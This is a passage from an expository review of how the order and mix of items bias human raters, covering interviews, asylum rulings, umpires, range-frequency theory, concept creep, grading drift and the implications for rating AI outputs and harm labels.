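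These results rule out the simplest versions of the rival explanations. Ordinary learning and a plain quota cannot explain why the previous candidate counted so much more than earlier ones. A simple gambler's fallacy, in which evaluators expect yes and no to alternate, cannot explain why the previous candidate's quality still mattered after controlling for the vote on that candidate. Two yeses in a row also showed no sign of lowering the next candidate's chances more than one did.

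More elaborate versions of these explanations remain possible. Evaluators could be learning what standard to apply while quickly forgetting earlier candidates, or they could expect quality to swing back after an unusually strong or weak candidate. Radbruch and Schiprowski accept that such versions could explain parts of the data, but each needs extra assumptions to fit the findings on similarity. They also leave open the possibility that a quota or learning produces the weaker influence of the session as a whole.

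Another possibility is that the interview changes. An evaluator who has just met an excellent candidate might ask the next one harder questions, much as Haar's participants did with students they expected to do well. The next candidate would then perform worse, which would account for part of the drop in ratings. Ratings alone cannot separate this effect from harsher judgment. The problem doesn't arise with stored AI outputs, loan applications or recorded pitches, which are fixed before the evaluator sees them.

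### Asylum judges, loan officers and umpires

Chen and colleagues studied three kinds of decisions, including 150,357 asylum rulings by 357 American immigration judges between 1985 and 2013. Courts assign cases to judges at random, and judges take them in the order of filing. Across all cases, a judge who had just granted asylum was only 0.5 percentage points less likely to grant it to the next applicant. The drop was 3.3 points for consecutive cases that were heard on the same day, were both started by the applicant or both by the government, and came before judges who granted between 20% and 80% of comparable applications. Narrowing the sample makes sense because a judge who refuses nearly everyone can rarely alternate between granting and refusing, but the larger figure doesn't describe asylum rulings in general. Within this narrower sample, the drop was 4.2 points larger when both applicants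 had the same nationality.

The loan data come from an experiment in India by Cole, Kanz and Klapper. Loan officers reviewed six real, already processed applications per session in random order, knowing that their decisions would not affect any actual loan. Some earned 20 rupees for every approval, whether the loan was good or bad, and nothing for a rejection. These officers were 8 percentage points less likely to approve an application if they had approved the previous one. Among those who approved between 30% and 70% of applications in their other sessions, the difference was 23 points. When pay depended on accuracy, the difference was about 5 points for these moderate officers and close to zero for officers overall.

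The experiment's design could have produced a negative correlation by itself. Most sessions contained exactly four good loans and two bad ones, so after a good loan the next one was more likely to be bad. Chen and colleagues reply that officers didn't know this, and that anyone who had worked it out would have used it most when they were paid for accuracy, which is the opposite of what happened. The size of the effect is also evidence against this explanation. Officers approved 78% of good loans and 62% of bad ones. Because they distinguished the two so poorly, judging each file separately would have produced a drop of only about half a percentage point.

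Baseball gives the cleanest measure of error because cameras record where each pitch went. When a batter doesn't swing, the umpire must call the pitch a strike if it crossed a defined zone and a ball if it didn't. In about 1.5 million such calls, umpires were 0.9 percentage points less likely to call a strike if their previous call was a strike, with the pitch's location held constant. When the two calls were on consecutive pitches, the drop was 1.5 points. The drop was ten to fifteen times larger for pitches near the edge of the zone than for obvious ones, which fits the gambler's fallacy, although any bias can more easily affect a close call. It was also larger after correct calls than after wrong ones, so umpires were not simply making up for earlier mistakes.

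Chen and colleagues convert such drops into the share of decisions that would have gone the other way without the effect. If a is the overall rate of yeses, the share is 2 × drop × a × (1 − a), assuming that the effect leaves a unchanged. Applying the formula to the interviews and the consecutive pitches as well allows a comparison:

| Decisions | Drop after a yes, in points | Share of decisions changed |
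|---|---|---|
| Study-grant interviews | 5.7 | 2.7% |
| Consulting interviews | 13.1 | 5.6% |
| Asylum rulings, narrower set | 3.3 | 1.6% |
| Loans, flat pay | 8 | 2.6% |
| Loans, flat pay, moderate officers | 23 | 9% |
| Consecutive pitches | 1.5 | 0.6% |

Chen and colleagues favor the gambler's fallacy as the explanation. Compared with rulings after two refusals, asylum judges in the narrower set were 5.5 percentage points less likely to grant asylum after two grants, and 3.7 points less likely after a refusal followed by a grant. There was no detectable difference after a grant followed by a refusal. This is evidence against a quota, because under a quota the order of the two verdicts should not matter. It is weaker evidence for the gambler's fallacy over contrast, because distinguishing those two depends on the difference between 5.5 and 3.7, which was not statistically significant. Umpires'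 calls did show the full ranking in the table of predictions, but contrast with the last two pitches could also produce it.

Chen and colleagues called contrast an unlikely explanation in a 2014 draft, but by 2016 they wrote that they could not rule it out. Their main argument against it is that the previous decision predicted the next one in the asylum and loan data, while the measured quality of the previous case did not reliably improve the prediction. Radbruch and Schiprowski got the opposite result with interviews. Chen and colleagues' null result is weaker evidence, because a poor measure of quality can miss a real effect, and the judge's decision may reflect what the judge saw better than a prediction from the file does. Contrast is the better-supported explanation for the interviews, but it is still unclear whether it explains the decisions of judges, loan officers and umpires.

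The studies also disagree about whether experience reduces the effect. The drop was smaller among asylum judges with more than eight years on the bench and among older and more experienced loan officers, but not among more experienced interviewers in Germany. Chen and colleagues suggest that experienced judges may have the same false expectations but rely more on the evidence in front of them.

The negative pattern isn't universal either. Radbruch and Schiprowski cite a study by Jin and colleagues in which physicians' consecutive decisions were positively correlated.

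### Daily totals and eroding generosity

Interviewers can follow a quota that nobody has set. Simonsohn and Gino (2013), in *Daily Horizons*, proposed that interviewers expect each day's applicants to resemble the whole pool, a habit they call narrow bracketing. An interviewer who has already recommended three applicants warmly may then hesitate over a fourth, even though grouping applicants by day is arbitrary. They tested this on 9,323 interviews that 31 interviewers conducted for an American business school, at an average of 4.5 a day.

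Simonsohn and Gino predicted each applicant's score, on a scale from 1 to 5, from the same interviewer's average score earlier that day. From the third interview of the day onwards, each extra point in that average lowered the next score by 0.09 to 0.12 points, depending on the controls. An increase of one standard deviation in the average lowered the next score by about 0.075 points. To offset that, an applicant would have needed about 30 more points on the GMAT, the standard admission test for business schools. The effect disappeared when Simonsohn and Gino shuffled each interviewer's applicants across days.

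One of their two reasons for preferring bracketing to contrast is that interviewers also gave five subscores, for qualities such as communication and drive, and contrast should affect these too. None of the subscores showed a statistically significant effect, and neither did their average. But the estimate for the average was −0.051 (p = 0.22), which implies a 95% interval of roughly −0.13 to +0.03. The estimate for the overall score, −0.088, is well inside that interval, so the test cannot show that subscores behave differently.

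The other reason is that the coefficient became more negative toward the end of the day, from −0.02 with two interviews left to −0.06 with one left and −0.10 for the last interview, as one would expect if interviewers were trying to balance a daily total. Simonsohn and Gino note that contrast could also grow during a day, but their pattern differs from the German one. In the second interview of the day, when the average consists of a single previous score, they found a coefficient of only −0.03, whereas Radbruch and Schiprowski found that the previous candidate's influence was strongest at the start of a session. Contrast was probably the main cause in Germany, and concern about the daily total may have mattered more at the business school.

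The business school data call for some caution. On Many Co-Authors (2023), a site where Gino's collaborators report who handled the data in their joint papers, Simonsohn wrote that the files had come through Gino. The university could no longer check them against its records. Simonsohn had examined the files and, as of September 2023, saw no sign of tampering.

Vives Moya, Fernández Navia and colleagues (2021), in *Lenience breeds strictness*, report a related pattern in the selection of public school teachers, where committees assessed candidates in an order unrelated to their ability. They count a grade as generous if it is the lowest one that lets a candidate continue. For each such grade, later candidates' probability of passing fell by 7.7% (n = 11,281). They call this the generosity-erosion effect.

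Contrast explains this result poorly, because a candidate who barely passes is unlikely to make the next one look worse by comparison. An informal quota fits better, with the committee keeping a running count of favours. A committee that thinks it has been too lenient may also correct itself. However, the lowest passing grade doesn't always indicate generosity, since some candidates deserve it. A second analysis, of 3,171 observations from a setting chosen to test the limits of the effect, found no evidence of it, which makes this the least secure of the hiring results.

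### What Radbruch and Schiprowski tried

The grant programme tested the easiest remedy, telling evaluators about the problem. From January to March 2023, workshop organisers added an explanation of contrast effects to the usual briefing, with a summary of the research findings and advice on how to resist the effect. In all the comparisons, the drop after a yes was slightly larger than before, though not significantly so.

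Radbruch and Schiprowski conclude that the data rule out a reduction of half or more. This holds for their simplest comparison, between workshops before and after the change. But when they also used earlier years to allow for seasonal differences, the margin of error was wide enough to include a reduction of about four fifths. The result gives no reason to expect much from a short briefing, but it doesn't show that briefings are useless.

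Changing the order of candidates looks more promising, though the study tested this only in simulation. Radbruch and Schiprowski simulated an algorithm that starts with a random candidate and then always picks the one least like the previous candidate. This cut the average drop by about 40%, or by about 20% when the algorithm used only gender. The simulation assumes that the drop they had estimated at each level of similarity would stay the same under the new order.

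Extra interviews don't change each evaluator's bias, but they reduce its effect through averaging, since a candidate who follows a strong candidate in one interview may follow a weak one in another. In the simulations, halving the effect on final decisions took about ten interviews per candidate instead of three. The reduction is slow because the average quality of independent predecessors varies in proportion to one over the square root of their number. Going from three interviews to ten raises the number with a predecessor from two to nine, so the influence falls to √(2/9), or 47%, of its original size.

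Because interviews are expensive, Radbruch and Schiprowski suggest holding extra ones where they matter most. An organisation could flag an assessment that came right after an unusually strong or weak candidate and also decided the outcome, then discuss the case further or arrange another interview. Radbruch and Schiprowski did not simulate this procedure, so we don't know how many wrong decisions it would catch or how many sound ones it would reopen.

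## How the range of items seen sets the scale

Without a description of what the scores mean, raters judge each answer against the range of answers they have seen. An answer's score can therefore change with the rest of the set, even when the answer just before it stays the same. This matters most when comparing scores from two different sets, such as a model's outputs before and after further training.

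### Range-frequency theory

In 1965 the psychologist Allen Parducci proposed that people who rate things on a scale follow two principles. They divide the distance between the lowest and highest items into equal steps, one for each point on the scale. They also try to use every point about equally often. When most items sit near one end, the two principles conflict, and the rating is a compromise. The theory fits ratings of lifted weights, the sweetness of lemonades and even the pleasantness of facial expressions. Pollock, in *Theories of Contextual Judgement*, gives the formula:

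J = wR + (1 − w)F

J is the judgment, from 0 to 1. R is the item's place in the range, (item − lowest) / (highest − lowest). F is the item's place in the ranking, (rank − 1) / (N − 1), where N is the number of items and the lowest has rank 1. w is the weight of the range relative to the ranking, and experiments suggest it is about 0.5.

Take an answer worth 6 and put it in two sets of five. To translate J to a seven-point scale, multiply it by 6 and add 1:

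| Set | R | F | J | Seven-point score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 4, **6**, 10 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.625 | 4.75 |
| 2, **6**, 8, 9, 10 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 3.25 |

A rater limited to whole numbers would give the answer a 5 in the first set and a 3 in the second. Both sets run from 2 to 10, so the difference comes entirely from the answer's rank. The range also affects the score. If the best answer in the first set were worth 7 instead of 10, R would rise to 0.8 and the score to 5.65.

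It is less clear whether the set changes the rater's impression of an answer or only the number the rater picks for it. Mellers and Birnbaum (1983) attribute the effect to the step where the rater turns an impression into a response. If they are right, two raters who saw different sets may score an answer differently but have the same opinion of it, and they would agree if asked to compare it with another answer. But *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation*, a conference abstract, reports that the set also changed how alike colours looked to people who never had to categorise them. Some of the effect may therefore occur before the rater chooses a number.

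### Synthetic voices among better voices

Listening tests of synthetic speech show range effects in ratings of AI outputs. Listeners hear one clip at a time and rate it from 1 ("very bad") to 5 ("very good"), and a system's average rating is its mean opinion score. In *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*, Cooper and Yamagishi (2023) started from an earlier test of 187 systems, some of which were recordings of people. They selected the 93, 46, 23 and 11 systems with the highest original scores, and had 200 new listeners each rate clips from only one of these sets.

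Scores fell most for systems near the bottom of their new set. The largest drop in each of the four tests was between 0.89 and 1.28 points, on a scale that spans only four points. Listeners who heard only the top 11 systems gave many clips a 1, although no clip from those systems had received a 1 in the original test. The best systems' scores hardly changed, and the largest gain was 0.15 points.

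Cooper and Yamagishi didn't repeat the full test with their new listeners, who may have been stricter than the original ones. Comparing the sets of 11 and 23 is less open to this objection, because their listeners were recruited in the same way. The system that fell by 1.28 points in the set of 11 fell by 0.89 in the set of 23, so its score was 0.39 points lower in the narrower set. But this is only one system, and it stands out because it fell furthest, so chance may have inflated the difference.

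The listeners only partly stretched their scores to fill the scale. Even those who heard only the top 11 systems gave high scores more often than low ones, presumably because they had heard worse synthetic voices elsewhere. A formula that includes only the items in the session will therefore tend to overstate the effect of their range when the items are of a familiar kind.

Cooper and Yamagishi describe an earlier experiment in which listeners rated three systems from a 2013 competition alongside four modern ones. The old systems scored a full point lower than they had in 2013. Their order stayed the same, but a significant difference between two of them disappeared, perhaps because the better voices led listeners to rate the old ones within a narrower part of the scale. Another experiment gave listeners fixed reference clips to anchor the scale, but scores still depended on how many of the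 other clips were good or bad. Range-frequency theory predicts this, because reference clips can fix the ends of the range but not a clip's rank among the others.

Published scores for Tacotron 2, a speech system from Google, fell from 4.53 in 2018 to 4.20 in 2020 and 3.01 in 2022. The drop shows that treating a score from one test as a fixed property of the system would be misleading. It doesn't measure the range effect, because the tests differed in their listeners, sentences and training data.

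### Why early scores avoid the extremes

Range-frequency theory describes a rater who knows the set of items, but at the start of a session the rater doesn't yet know how good or bad the items will get. Unkelbach, Memmert and their colleagues argue that raters have to calibrate their scale by learning which performances go with which scores, and that they avoid extreme scores until they have done so. If the top score is 7, a rater who gives it to the first answer can't score a better one higher, while a first score of 4 leaves room in both directions.

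If judges avoid extreme scores until they have seen the range of items, a brilliant first item gets too low a score and a terrible one too high a score. Unkelbach and Memmert (2014), in *Serial Position Effects in Evaluative Judgments*, conclude that going early hurts good performers and helps bad ones. Rotthoff suggests that early scores in gymnastics are low because judges save their top marks, but this doesn't explain why bad performers benefit from going early. Calibration can also widen the spread of scores during a session without changing the average, so an analyst who checks only whether scores rise or fall can miss it.

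Unkelbach and Memmert first used the idea to explain why football referees show few yellow cards early in a match. That evidence is ambiguous, since a referee may also hold cards back to manage the game. Oral examinations are closer to rating tasks. Unkelbach and colleagues found in 2012 that examiners, even highly experienced ones, avoided extreme grades for the first candidates. The avoidance disappeared when examiners graded everyone at the end of the series, but this relies on memory, which makes it impractical for long series.

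In *A theory-based intervention to prevent calibration effects in serial sport performance evaluations*, Fasold, Memmert and Unkelbach (2015) tested showing raters the range in advance, a remedy that suits longer series. They analysed the grades of 56 handball coaches, who each watched 20 short videos from a talent test for children aged 11 and 12. Some coaches graded a dribbling course with two shots at goal, and others graded a gymnastics routine. Grades ran from 1.0 (best) to 5.0 (worst), and every coach saw the videos in a different random order. Before starting, about half the coaches watched the two best and two worst performances from an earlier test.

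The researchers then counted how often coaches gave a 1.0 or a 5.0:

| Task and group | First ten videos | Last ten videos |
|---|---|---|
| Dribbling, no preview | 2 of 150 | 8 of 150 |
| Dribbling, preview | 11 of 150 | 9 of 150 |
| Gymnastics, no preview | 5 of 130 | 9 of 130 |
| Gymnastics, preview | 15 of 130 | 14 of 130 |

As the calibration account predicts, coaches with the preview gave significantly more extreme grades than those without it in the first ten videos of both tasks (p = 0.01 and 0.02), but not in the last ten.

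The evidence that coaches without the preview became less cautious over time is weaker. Fasold and colleagues compared each count with the number expected if extreme grades were equally common in all conditions. On a one-sided test, the early shortage of extreme grades was significant for dribbling (p = 0.04) but not for gymnastics (p = 0.06). The extra extreme grades from coaches who had the preview also raise the expected number. A more direct comparison uses only the coaches without the preview, who gave 7 extreme grades in the first half and 17 in the second. Even if every grade were independent of the others, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 6% of the time. When the researchers also counted the second-best and second-worst grades as extreme, the early avoidance remained for dribbling but disappeared for gymnastics.

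The experiment also doesn't show that the preview made grades more accurate, because the researchers counted extreme grades without checking whether they went to the best and worst children. No group watched four average performances first, so some of the benefit could come from any kind of warm-up. A preview from last year's test helps only if this year's extremes are similar. In a 2023 paper, Zorn and Unkelbach consider contrast as another explanation for these early scores. An excellent performance may look more impressive after ten ordinary ones, which would produce the same pattern even in raters who feel no need to save their top grades.

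Still, a preview takes little effort, and the theory gives a good reason to choose extreme examples over typical ones. A preview would not help with tiredness, which sets in later.

### When clear cases become rare

Range and rank can also affect yes-or-no verdicts by moving the threshold for a yes. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed 21 students 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from purple to blue, and asked whether each was blue. Half of the first 200 dots came from the blue side of the spectrum. That share then fell to 6% for one group and stayed at half for the other. By the end, the group that saw fewer blue dots was calling dots blue that it had called "not blue" at the start, while the other group's verdicts did not change.

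The shift was hard to prevent. It occurred when the researchers told students that blue dots would become less common, when the share of blue dots dropped suddenly instead of gradually, and when the researchers told students to give the same dot the same answer throughout. When they also offered a $10 bonus to the five most consistent students, the shift was about 30% smaller than with no instruction, based on the statistical model's coefficients. When blue dots became more common, the effect reversed and students called fewer dots blue.

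Two further experiments used more complex concepts. In one, 48 students judged whether computer-generated faces were threatening. As threatening faces became rare, the students began to judge faces threatening that they had earlier judged harmless. In the other, 84 students played members of an ethics board and approved or rejected 240 short research proposals. One ambiguous proposal was to give people a plant that causes itching and present it as a remedy for itching. As the share of clearly unethical proposals fell from a third to 4%, students rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

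Range-frequency theory can explain this. A dot exactly halfway between the purplest and the bluest has an R of 0.5. When half of the dots are blue, it ranks above half of them, so F and J are both 0.5. When only 6% are blue, it ranks above 94% of the dots, so F is 0.94 and J rises to 0.72. If a person says "blue" whenever J is above 0.5, the border moves from the middle of the spectrum to a point about 35% of the way from purple to blue. The calculation assumes that the person compares each dot only with recent ones.

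The theory also suggests that extending the range can stop the shift. Adding more extreme members to the rare category lowers R for ambiguous items, which offsets the rise in F. Albrecht and Spektor report in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* that Levari tried this in 2022 and that it reduced or eliminated the effect.

The shift may instead be the sum of many small effects from one item to the next. A reanalysis of the 2018 experiments found that previous items and responses influenced verdicts even when the share of blue dots was constant, and that the strength of this influence predicted how far the concept would later shift. *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation* replicated the colour result twice and found that both range-frequency theory and a rival model could predict its size and timing. The experiments so far don't settle which is right.

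### Replications, failures and the role of feedback

In the most important follow-up, *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) found that the direction of the shift depends on whether people learn if they were right. They ran the dot task online and reduced the share of blue dots from 50% to 10%. When the 51 participants got no feedback, their concept of blue widened as before. When they learned after every dot whether their answer was correct, it narrowed, and they missed even some of the clearest blue dots. This matches research on baggage screening and cancer detection, where people miss more targets when targets are rare.

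Lyu and colleagues suggest that people without feedback notice that they are saying "yes" less often, suspect that they have become too strict, and compensate. With feedback, people see their errors, which are mostly false alarms when few items are targets, so they become more reluctant to say "yes". A second experiment with rounded and bumpy shapes gave similar results, except that people who had done the task with feedback first did not later widen what they counted as a target. In a study that Lyu and colleagues cite, professional fingerprint examiners also became stricter with feedback, but their strictness did not change without it.

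Results for other concepts are mixed. In *'Concept creep' in perceptions of mental illness* (2024), Speerforck, Jürgensen and colleagues asked 138 students in Germany whether statements such as "A person has few social contacts and tends to withdraw" described part of a mental illness. When descriptions of severe symptoms became rare, students applied the label more widely. The effect was small (p = 0.02), and the researchers estimated that the experiment had only a 65% chance of detecting an effect of that size.

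Devine and colleagues reported in 2022 that young women called more bodies overweight as thin bodies became more common. Clearer Thinking, an organisation that replicates published psychology experiments, repeated this one with 201 women and found no significant effect. It attributes this to the design, which showed very few bodies in the ambiguous range, and says the failure isn't strong evidence against the hypothesis. That seems to understate the evidence against the original result. The original experiment had the same design, and its estimate of the key coefficient was 3.85. The replication's estimate was 0.53, with a 95% interval from −0.38 to 1.43. Low sensitivity would make that interval wide, but it is narrow enough to exclude an effect anywhere near the original.

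Even the basic colour result has not always replicated. In a March 2026 comment on FORRT's *Prevalence-induced concept change*, a page that seeks volunteers for replications, a researcher reported reproducing the first experiment's results from the original data, but said that a student they supervised had failed to replicate the experiment with new participants online. Online testing alone can't explain the failure, because Lyu and colleagues found the effect online.

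### Harm labels for a model that rarely misbehaves

Harm labelling shares the main features of these experiments. Suppose that a team labels 1,000 chatbot responses before safety training and another 1,000 after it. In the first round, 200 responses are clearly harmful and 200 are borderline. Labellers flag all of the clear cases and 30% of the borderline ones, which makes 260 responses, or 26%. After training, only 20 are clearly harmful and 200 are still borderline. With the same standard, labellers would flag 80 responses, or 8%. But if they flag half of the borderline ones because clear cases are now rare, they would flag 120, or 12%, and the training would look less effective than it was.

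Feedback could produce the opposite error. If labellers became more cautious, missed 4 of the 20 clear cases and flagged only 10% of the borderline ones, the measured rate would be 3.6%. This error is worse for a safety decision because the team would overestimate its progress and overlook harmful responses. Labellers who hear about their mistakes only on occasional test items get partial feedback, and Lyu and colleagues note that its effects are unknown.

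The ethics-board experiment is the best guide to what labellers would do without feedback, since it used short texts with no time limit and asked for a moral verdict. But those students were given only the word "ethical", while harm labellers often have a written policy with examples. If the policy settles the borderline cases, labellers' standards can shift less. The fingerprint result also suggests that trained people may keep their standard better. However, the experiments changed the mix of items within one session, but a safety team may bring in new labellers for each round. People who have never seen the old model's worst responses have no earlier standard to keep, and according to range-frequency theory they would base theirs on the milder responses from the start.

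It is therefore reasonable to expect borderline labels to shift somewhat when harmful outputs become rare, but these experiments are not enough to predict how far or even in which direction.

### When it makes sense to use the range

Adjusting a scale to the items at hand isn't necessarily a mistake. If nobody has said what a 40 or an 80 means, there is no correct score, and the set is the best available clue to what the person asking wants to know. A rater who gives eleven good voices almost the same score, following some private absolute standard, tells the researchers little about which voice is better. Cooper and Yamagishi looked at the top 11 systems from a test of 187. That test had found significant differences between only two pairs of them. A test with just those 11 found significant differences between 25 pairs, with a similar number of ratings for each system.

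Within one set, the range-frequency formula also keeps the items in order, because a better item has both a higher R and a higher rank, and so always gets a higher J. Using the range does no harm if the only purpose is to rank the items in the set and raters know the set before they score. Raters who don't know the set yet have a defensible reason to avoid extremes, since an early 7 might force them to give the same score to a much better answer later. But this caution can unfairly lower the score of an excellent item that comes first.

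The argument fails once someone compares scores from different sets. In the worked example, an answer worth 8 in the second set has an R of 0.75 and an F of 0.5, which gives it a J of 0.625, the same as the answer worth 6 in the first set. If the two sets came from two models, the scores would not show the difference between these answers, however carefully someone rated each set. A fixed pass mark has the same problem, because whether an answer reaches it depends partly on the set.

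Judging items against the range seen also fails when the concept is supposed to stay fixed. Levari and colleagues point out that a shopper should accept speckled bananas as ripe when yellow ones run out, but that police officers should not start treating jaywalking as assault when violent crime falls. The meaning of "harmful", like that of "assault", should usually stay fixed. Instructions for making a weapon are equally dangerous in a batch of poems and in a batch of worse instructions, but a rater who judges by the range may let the mildest of fifty dangerous answers pass. For some other questions about AI outputs, such as which of ten drafts to send, the standard should depend on the options available, as it does for the bananas. A score used for both purposes needs descriptions or examples that fix what its points mean, and the experiment with reference clips suggests that even these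 won't remove the effect entirely.

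## Drift over a session: position, learning and fatigue

Scores can also change with the number of items a rater has already judged, whatever those items were like. Fatigue can cause this position drift, and scores can also fall because a rater gets better at spotting mistakes or slowly becomes stricter. People often blame fatigue and recommend breaks or shorter sessions, but rest may not change the other two causes.

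### What each cause predicts

Fatigue should make scores less accurate, and accuracy should recover after a break. Fatigue need not lower the average score, because a tired rater who guesses will score some answers too high and others too low. If a tired rater falls back on a default instead, scores will drift towards that default, which depends on the task. A parole judge's default is to refuse parole, while a teacher who has to justify every lost mark may default to giving full marks.

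Learning should make scores more accurate, though it can lower the average if the rater overlooked mistakes at first and catches them later. If the rater's standard drifts, all scores shift in the same direction without becoming more erratic.

The order in which cases arrive can make scores appear to drift even if the rater doesn't change. If weaker students hand in their work late and a teacher grades in order of submission, the later scores will be lower because the work is worse.

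| Cause | Erratic scoring late in the session | After a break | If the order is random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | More | Recovery | Drift remains |
| Learning | Less | Little change | Drift remains |
| Moving standard | Same | Depends on why it moved | Drift remains |
| Order of arrival | Same | Depends on the timetable | Drift disappears |

Suppose a rater early in a session gives scores of 5, 6, 6, 6 and 7 to five answers that each deserve a 6. Fatigue might later change these scores to 3, 4, 6, 8 and 9, which still average 6. A stricter standard might instead change them to 4, 5, 5, 5 and 6, which average 5 but are no more scattered than before. To distinguish fatigue from a stricter standard, a study needs items of known quality, or it needs to show the same items early in the session to some raters and late to others. Most studies of drift do neither and rely on averages.

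### The Canvas grading records

*30 Million Canvas Grading Records Reveal Widespread Sequential Bias*, by Pei, Wang and Li at the University of Michigan, is the largest study of drift. It uses eight years of data from Canvas, a website where students hand in work and teachers grade it. The grading tool lists submissions alphabetically by surname by default, so a teacher who follows the list always grades the Andersons before the Zhus.

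The 30 million records are submissions graded by people between 2014 and 2022. Pei and colleagues removed unsuitable assignments, such as attendance marks, pass/fail tasks and work that took less than five seconds per student to grade. This left about 10 million records. The main estimate uses 4.4 million of them, from queues of 5 to 60 submissions per grader.

They converted each score to standard deviations above or below the average for its assignment, and compared each block of ten places in the queue with the first ten. Comparing blocks can reveal a rise followed by a fall, which a straight line would miss. The regression includes a separate constant for each grader (a fixed effect) to account for that person's general leniency, and controls for class size and many student characteristics, including gender, ethnicity, nationality and grade averages.

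Scores fell steadily along the queue, while regrade requests, in which students complained about their grade or asked for a new one, became more common:

| Place in the queue | Score, all graders (SD) | Score, quasi-random order (SD) | Regrade requests (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11–20 | −0.05 | −0.06 | +0.06 |
| 21–30 | −0.08 | −0.10 | +0.11 |
| 31–40 | −0.11 | −0.12 | +0.15 |
| 41–50 | −0.15 | −0.18 | +0.23 |
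| 51–60 | −0.21 | −0.26 | +0.32 |

Comments also became harsher. About 30% of submissions had a comment, and Pei and colleagues used language models to rate the tone of these comments. Those on submissions in places 51 to 60 were 0.14 standard deviations more negative and 0.08 standard deviations less polite than those on the first ten submissions.

The position estimates may reflect which submissions were graded late, rather than a change in the graders. "Quasi-random" means only that the order had little correlation with the alphabet. A grader who jumps around the list may leave confusing or incomplete work until last, which would lower the late scores without any drift. Work that students hand in late raises the same problem. When Pei and colleagues removed the last 10% of submissions to arrive, the drop for places 51 to 60 shrank from 0.21 to 0.18.

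The alphabetical default provides better evidence, because a surname doesn't depend on the quality of one piece of work. Pei and colleagues compared graders who followed the alphabet with graders who used a quasi-random order. Under alphabetical grading, students with surnames from A to E gained 0.016 standard deviations and those from U to Z lost 0.017. The paper's text gives effects about ten times as large, but its regression table and graph both show the smaller ones.

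The small figures also fit the university's account. According to UMSI News' *Keeping up with the Joneses?* (2024), students with surnames early in the alphabet gained 0.3 points out of 100 and those with surnames late in the alphabet lost 0.3. This 0.6-point gap equals 0.033 standard deviations if grades have a standard deviation of about 18 points, which is plausible. For the larger figures to be right, the standard deviation would have to be about 2 points.

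Among the roughly 5% of graders who work from Z to A, the gap reversed, and students with surnames late in the alphabet did better than those with early ones. Differences between the students can't easily explain this, because which surnames do better depends on the direction of grading.

The surname gap can be used to check the size of the drift. In the full sample, 66% of submissions from students in the A–E group were in the first ten places, compared with 25% for U–Z. Combining the two groups' places with the table's estimates for all graders gives an expected gap of about 0.04 standard deviations. The gap should be larger among graders who follow the alphabet, because their order separates the groups more. The measured gap is 0.033, which is evidence that position affects scores, but probably by less than the table suggests.

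### Regrade requests as a measure of quality

Pei and colleagues recognise that lower scores could come from graders getting better at finding mistakes. They therefore measure grading quality by regrade requests, assuming that students complain more when a grade is inaccurate. A program flagged comments containing words such as "regrade" or "score". In a manual check of 50 comments, more than 80% of those it flagged did question the grading.

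Students may also complain simply because their grade is low. Pei and colleagues write that they controlled for the score, but their regression table lists no such control. Even with that control, a moving standard could produce more complaints. If two students each got a 7, but the grader became one point stricter between them, the second student's work deserved an 8 by the earlier standard. That student has more reason to complain, although the grader's judgments are no more erratic than before.

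A more serious problem is that the study orders submissions by the date of the latest change to their grades. If a student complains and the grader changes the mark a week later, the submission moves to the end of the order, so the complaint has caused the late position. The size of the increase suggests that this affects the result. The standard deviations in the paper imply that fewer than one submission in a thousand led to a regrade request. An increase of 0.32 percentage points, or about three per thousand, is several times that average rate, which seems large for an effect of fatigue.

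Comparing students by surname avoids most of this problem, since a surname stays the same when a grade changes. Under alphabetical grading, A–E students made about three fewer requests per 10,000 submissions than under quasi-random grading. P–T students made about two more, a difference of borderline significance. U–Z students, who usually come last, showed no clear change. These results are weak evidence that grading quality declines, and they still don't distinguish worse grading from stricter grading.

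Pei told UMSI News that the researchers "kind of suspect" fatigue as a major cause. The harsher comments would fit a tired, irritable grader. But a grader trying to save effort might be more likely to miss mistakes than to deduct extra marks, and a stricter standard would explain both the scores and the comments. The timestamps show when graders paused, so the data could support a better test. If fatigue is the cause, scores should recover after a long pause, though a standard that resets overnight would look similar. A more conclusive test would have a second person grade a random sample without seeing the first marks. Fatigue would make late marks wrong more often in both directions, while a stricter standard would make them too low by a fairly constant amount.

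Two smaller studies cited by Pei and colleagues found no significant link between grading order and score. In April 2024 the Michigan study was still under review at a journal, and the figures here are from a 2023 draft. Its best-supported finding is a small disadvantage for work that teachers grade late, but the cause has not been established.

### Running order in contests

In contests, however, scores tend to rise with position or stay flat. *Save the last dance for me* (Bruine de Bruin, 2005) examined the Eurovision Song Contest, where juries have scored songs either straight after each performance or after hearing all of them. Later songs tended to get higher ratings under both procedures. So did later performances in the World and European figure skating championships, where judges score each performance straight away.

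Bruine de Bruin suggests that judges form an impression of each performance as it happens, regardless of when they write down the score. If so, delaying the scores would not remove the drift, although it did stop the oral examiners in Unkelbach's research from avoiding extreme grades early on. If memory were the cause, the drift should appear mainly when judges score at the end, because they might then favour the songs they remember best, which in memory experiments are often the first and last.

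Gymnastics finals give a cleaner test because officials draw the order by lot. Across 572 women's routines, Joustra and colleagues found that each later place raised the execution score by 0.044 standard deviations (standard error 0.018), or about 0.3 standard deviations between the first and last of eight finalists. For 862 men's routines, the estimate was 0.006 per place, indistinguishable from zero.

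At the 2012 Olympics, Catalina Ponor and Aly Raisman tied on the balance beam, and Raisman won bronze on her higher execution score. Raisman had performed last and Ponor second. Across the women's results, scores rose by 0.01 to 0.03 points with each later place in the performing order, so the order could plausibly decide a tie like this one.

Joustra and colleagues offer two explanations for the difference between women and men. The first is that women's scores include artistry, such as how well a floor routine fits the music, which leaves judges more room for opinion. The second is that the gymnasts may respond differently to knowing what score they have to beat. In that case, the later routines are better or worse, and the judges haven't drifted.

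However, the estimates for women and men differ by 0.038, with a standard error of about 0.023, which is not statistically significant. The data could also be used to test the artistry explanation. If it is right, the rise should be largest on the beam and floor, where a gymnast can lose one or two points for artistry.

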